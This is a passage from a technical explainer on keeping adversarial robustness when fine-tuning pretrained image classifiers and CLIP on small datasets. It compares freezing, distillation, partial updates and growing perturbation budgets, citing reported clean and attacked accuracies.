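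Nern and colleagues found an exception when they updated all the weights of their robust ImageNet network on clean images. Accuracy under attack rose from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The frozen features were so unstable on these images that there was little robustness to lose, and fine-tuning made them somewhat more stable. It is unclear why clean training has this effect. A network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 followed the usual pattern, with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 falling from 42.2% to 3.9%.

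### Adversarial training in both stages

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune on adversarial images as well. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a wide ResNet on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR for five epochs. They compared this network with one adversarially trained from random weights for 100 epochs, testing both with 20-step attacks at 8/255.

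| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The network trained from scratch resisted attacks on all its CIFAR-10 training images but on fewer than half of the test images, so it needed more data, which ImageNet supplied. The extra images don't have to show the same things, since removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's accuracy by only about one point. Adversarially training only the last layer gave robust accuracies of 46.6% and 26.1%, slightly better than training from scratch.

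On small datasets of full-size photographs, the starting weights matter even more. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three starting points. CUB-200 has 200 kinds of bird and about 6,000 training images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD.

| Starting weights | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99% / 31.78% | 12.38% / 3.73% |
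| Standard ImageNet | 64.66% / 39.86% | 53.30% / 19.68% |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.90% / 48.37% | 65.74% / 26.60% |

### Keeping the robust features while learning the task

**Distillation** adds a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust network:

classification loss + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖,

where g₀ is the original network. Shafahi and colleagues used it to fine-tune a CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images. With the network frozen, clean accuracy was 72.05% and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 17.70%. With λ = 0.005 these became 79.35% and 17.61%, so seven points of clean accuracy came almost free. With λ close to zero they were 89.07% and 0.61%.

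The method helped less when Liu and colleagues added it to adversarial fine-tuning of an ImageNet ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it raised clean accuracy a little but lowered robustness. They suspect that the penalty keeps the network too close to its old features. Their own method, TWINS, trains two copies of the network with shared weights, one of which keeps the batch-normalisation averages from pre-training. On CIFAR-100, TWINS raised clean accuracy from 69.48% to 70.72% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 23.47% to 26.73%.

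A new last layer has random weights, so its first gradients are mostly noise and can damage good features in the earlier layers. To start from a robust last layer instead, Hua and colleagues first train that layer adversarially with the rest of the network frozen, then adversarially fine-tune the whole network.

**Updating few parameters** is a compromise between freezing the network and updating all of it. One version changes only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Others insert small trainable modules. The table compares these choices on the robust Swin, all with adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

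| Weights updated | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 81.79% / 65.7% | 69.88% / 40.4% | 84.16% / 26.6% |
| Biases and last layer | 79.50% / 65.8% | 66.69% / 46.2% | 90.25% / 52.3% |
| All, random last layer | 77.35% / 62.6% | 70.83% / 49.7% | 93.02% / 54.9% |
| All, robust last layer | 83.78% / 70.4% | 74.28% / 52.1% | 94.18% / 56.3% |

Starting from a robust last layer gave the best results throughout. When all weights were updated, it raised average accuracy under AutoAttack over five datasets from 48.3% to 57.0%. Most of that increase came from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose by 31 points. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the frozen network had in effect already learned the task. On the other four datasets, the average gain was about three points.

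Fine-tuning a small number of parameters produces a robust classifier only if the pretrained network is already robust. When Hua and colleagues started from a standard network, none of the methods that update few parameters reached 20% accuracy on Caltech-256 under PGD attacks at 8/255.

### Starting from a standard network or CLIP

Few robust networks are available for download, but many standard ones are. Hua and colleagues concluded that even CLIP, with its far larger training set, could not replace robust pre-training. Newer work suggests that this result was partly due to the training schedule.

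Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network often learns nothing about the new task for many epochs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech-256 and after epoch 30 of 50 on Aircraft. They instead train on clean images for 12 epochs, raise the budget steadily until epoch 37, and then hold it constant. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step APGD attack at 4/255.

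| Starting network | Aircraft, fixed budget | Aircraft, growing budget | Caltech-256, fixed budget | Caltech-256, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 8.40% / 2.90% | 53.10% / 11.10% | 67.47% / 40.02% | 76.55% / 34.74% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 63.10% / 41.80% | 66.50% / 36.20% | 71.25% / 48.83% | 75.49% / 47.60% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% | 83.27% / 61.54% | 89.41% / 61.45% |
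| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 78.30% / 62.00% | 80.20% / 49.70% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 87.92% / 66.89% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 3.10% / 2.50% | 81.70% / 50.70% | 61.76% / 42.13% | 81.19% / 52.68% |

A growing budget restores the clean accuracy of standard networks, but for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B the robust version is still clearly more accurate under attack. CLIP is less predictable. On Cars, the CLIP network with a growing budget reached 90.90% clean accuracy and 74.10% under attack, compared with 86.10% and 68.40% for the robust ConvNeXt-B at a fixed budget, so robust pre-training isn't always necessary.

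*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets. It adversarially fine-tuned them at 4/255 and tested them on clean images, corrupted images, and AutoAttack in three norms, including l2 at a budget of 2. When fine-tuning lasted five epochs or was limited to the last layer, robust networks took the top three places. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt-B came first, averaging about 66% over all the tests, and the best robust network came ninth, with 55%.

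But the winner had been pre-trained on ImageNet-22K, which is larger than the ImageNet-1K used for the robust network. A standard ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-1K averaged 55%, the same as the robust one. So with enough fine-tuning, robust pre-training made little difference to the average, while more pre-training data raised it substantially. Both networks did best with TRADES, whose loss includes a term for clean images. That term may be why the standard networks avoided the slow start that Ngnawé and colleagues describe.

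CLIP can also become robust without any images from the new task, since written descriptions of the classes serve as its final layer. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two main ways to fine-tune the image encoder. TeCoA trains it to classify adversarial images correctly, usually from ImageNet, and tends to overfit to that dataset. FARE uses no labels and keeps the features of a perturbed image close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image. This directly limits the feature change in the bound above, whatever classes the user names later.

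In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the original CLIP averages 62.03% clean accuracy on 14 datasets and 0.05% under attack. FARE's clean average is 59.45%, less than three points lower. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports clean accuracy 2.5 points above FARE's on average, after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. CLIP also has a text encoder, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains that adversarially too, which raised accuracy under attacks on text by more than 9.9 points.

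### A worked choice for a small dataset

A dataset like Caltech-256 has 257 kinds of object and at most around a hundred training photographs of each. Based on the reported results, a user with such a dataset has these options.

| Option | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT-B, clean fine-tuning | about 90% | at most about 10% |
| Frozen robust Swin, adversarially trained last layer | 81.79% | 65.7% |
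| Robust Swin, adversarial fine-tuning from a robust last layer | 83.78% | 70.4% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B, adversarial fine-tuning with a growing budget | 89.41% | 61.45% |

(The 10% is for PGD at 1/255, and a larger budget can only lower it.)

If attackers perturb a share q of the images, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times accuracy under attack. The fine-tuned Swin is more accurate overall than the standard model once q passes about 9%. The ConvNeXt-B passes the standard model at a very small q, because its clean accuracy is nearly the same, and it stays ahead of the Swin until q reaches about 39%. The 39% figure overstates the ConvNeXt-B's advantage, since it faced a weaker attack than the Swin. On Caltech-256, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 4.5 points more than PGD did, and a similar drop here would move the crossover to about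 30%. The networks also differ in design and training, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

The standard model is best for users who expect no attacks. The ConvNeXt-B is a good option for those who expect occasional attacks and have the compute for 50 epochs of adversarial training. For those who expect frequent attacks, fine-tuning the robust Swin is best.

The frozen network suits users with less computing power or data. Its accuracy is two points lower than the fine-tuned Swin's on clean images and about five points lower under attack. It keeps most of its robustness even if the last layer is trained only on clean images, which requires no attacks during training. With very few images per class, it may be the best choice. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues found that a frozen robust ResNet-50 with a last layer trained on clean images beat adversarial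 fine-tuning on both clean and attacked images. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust, but it took about three times as long and was still less accurate on clean images.

Before freezing any of the network's weights, it is worth measuring how far an attack moves its features on the new images. If they move much further than on ImageNet photographs, as they did for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, little of the frozen network's robustness will probably transfer.
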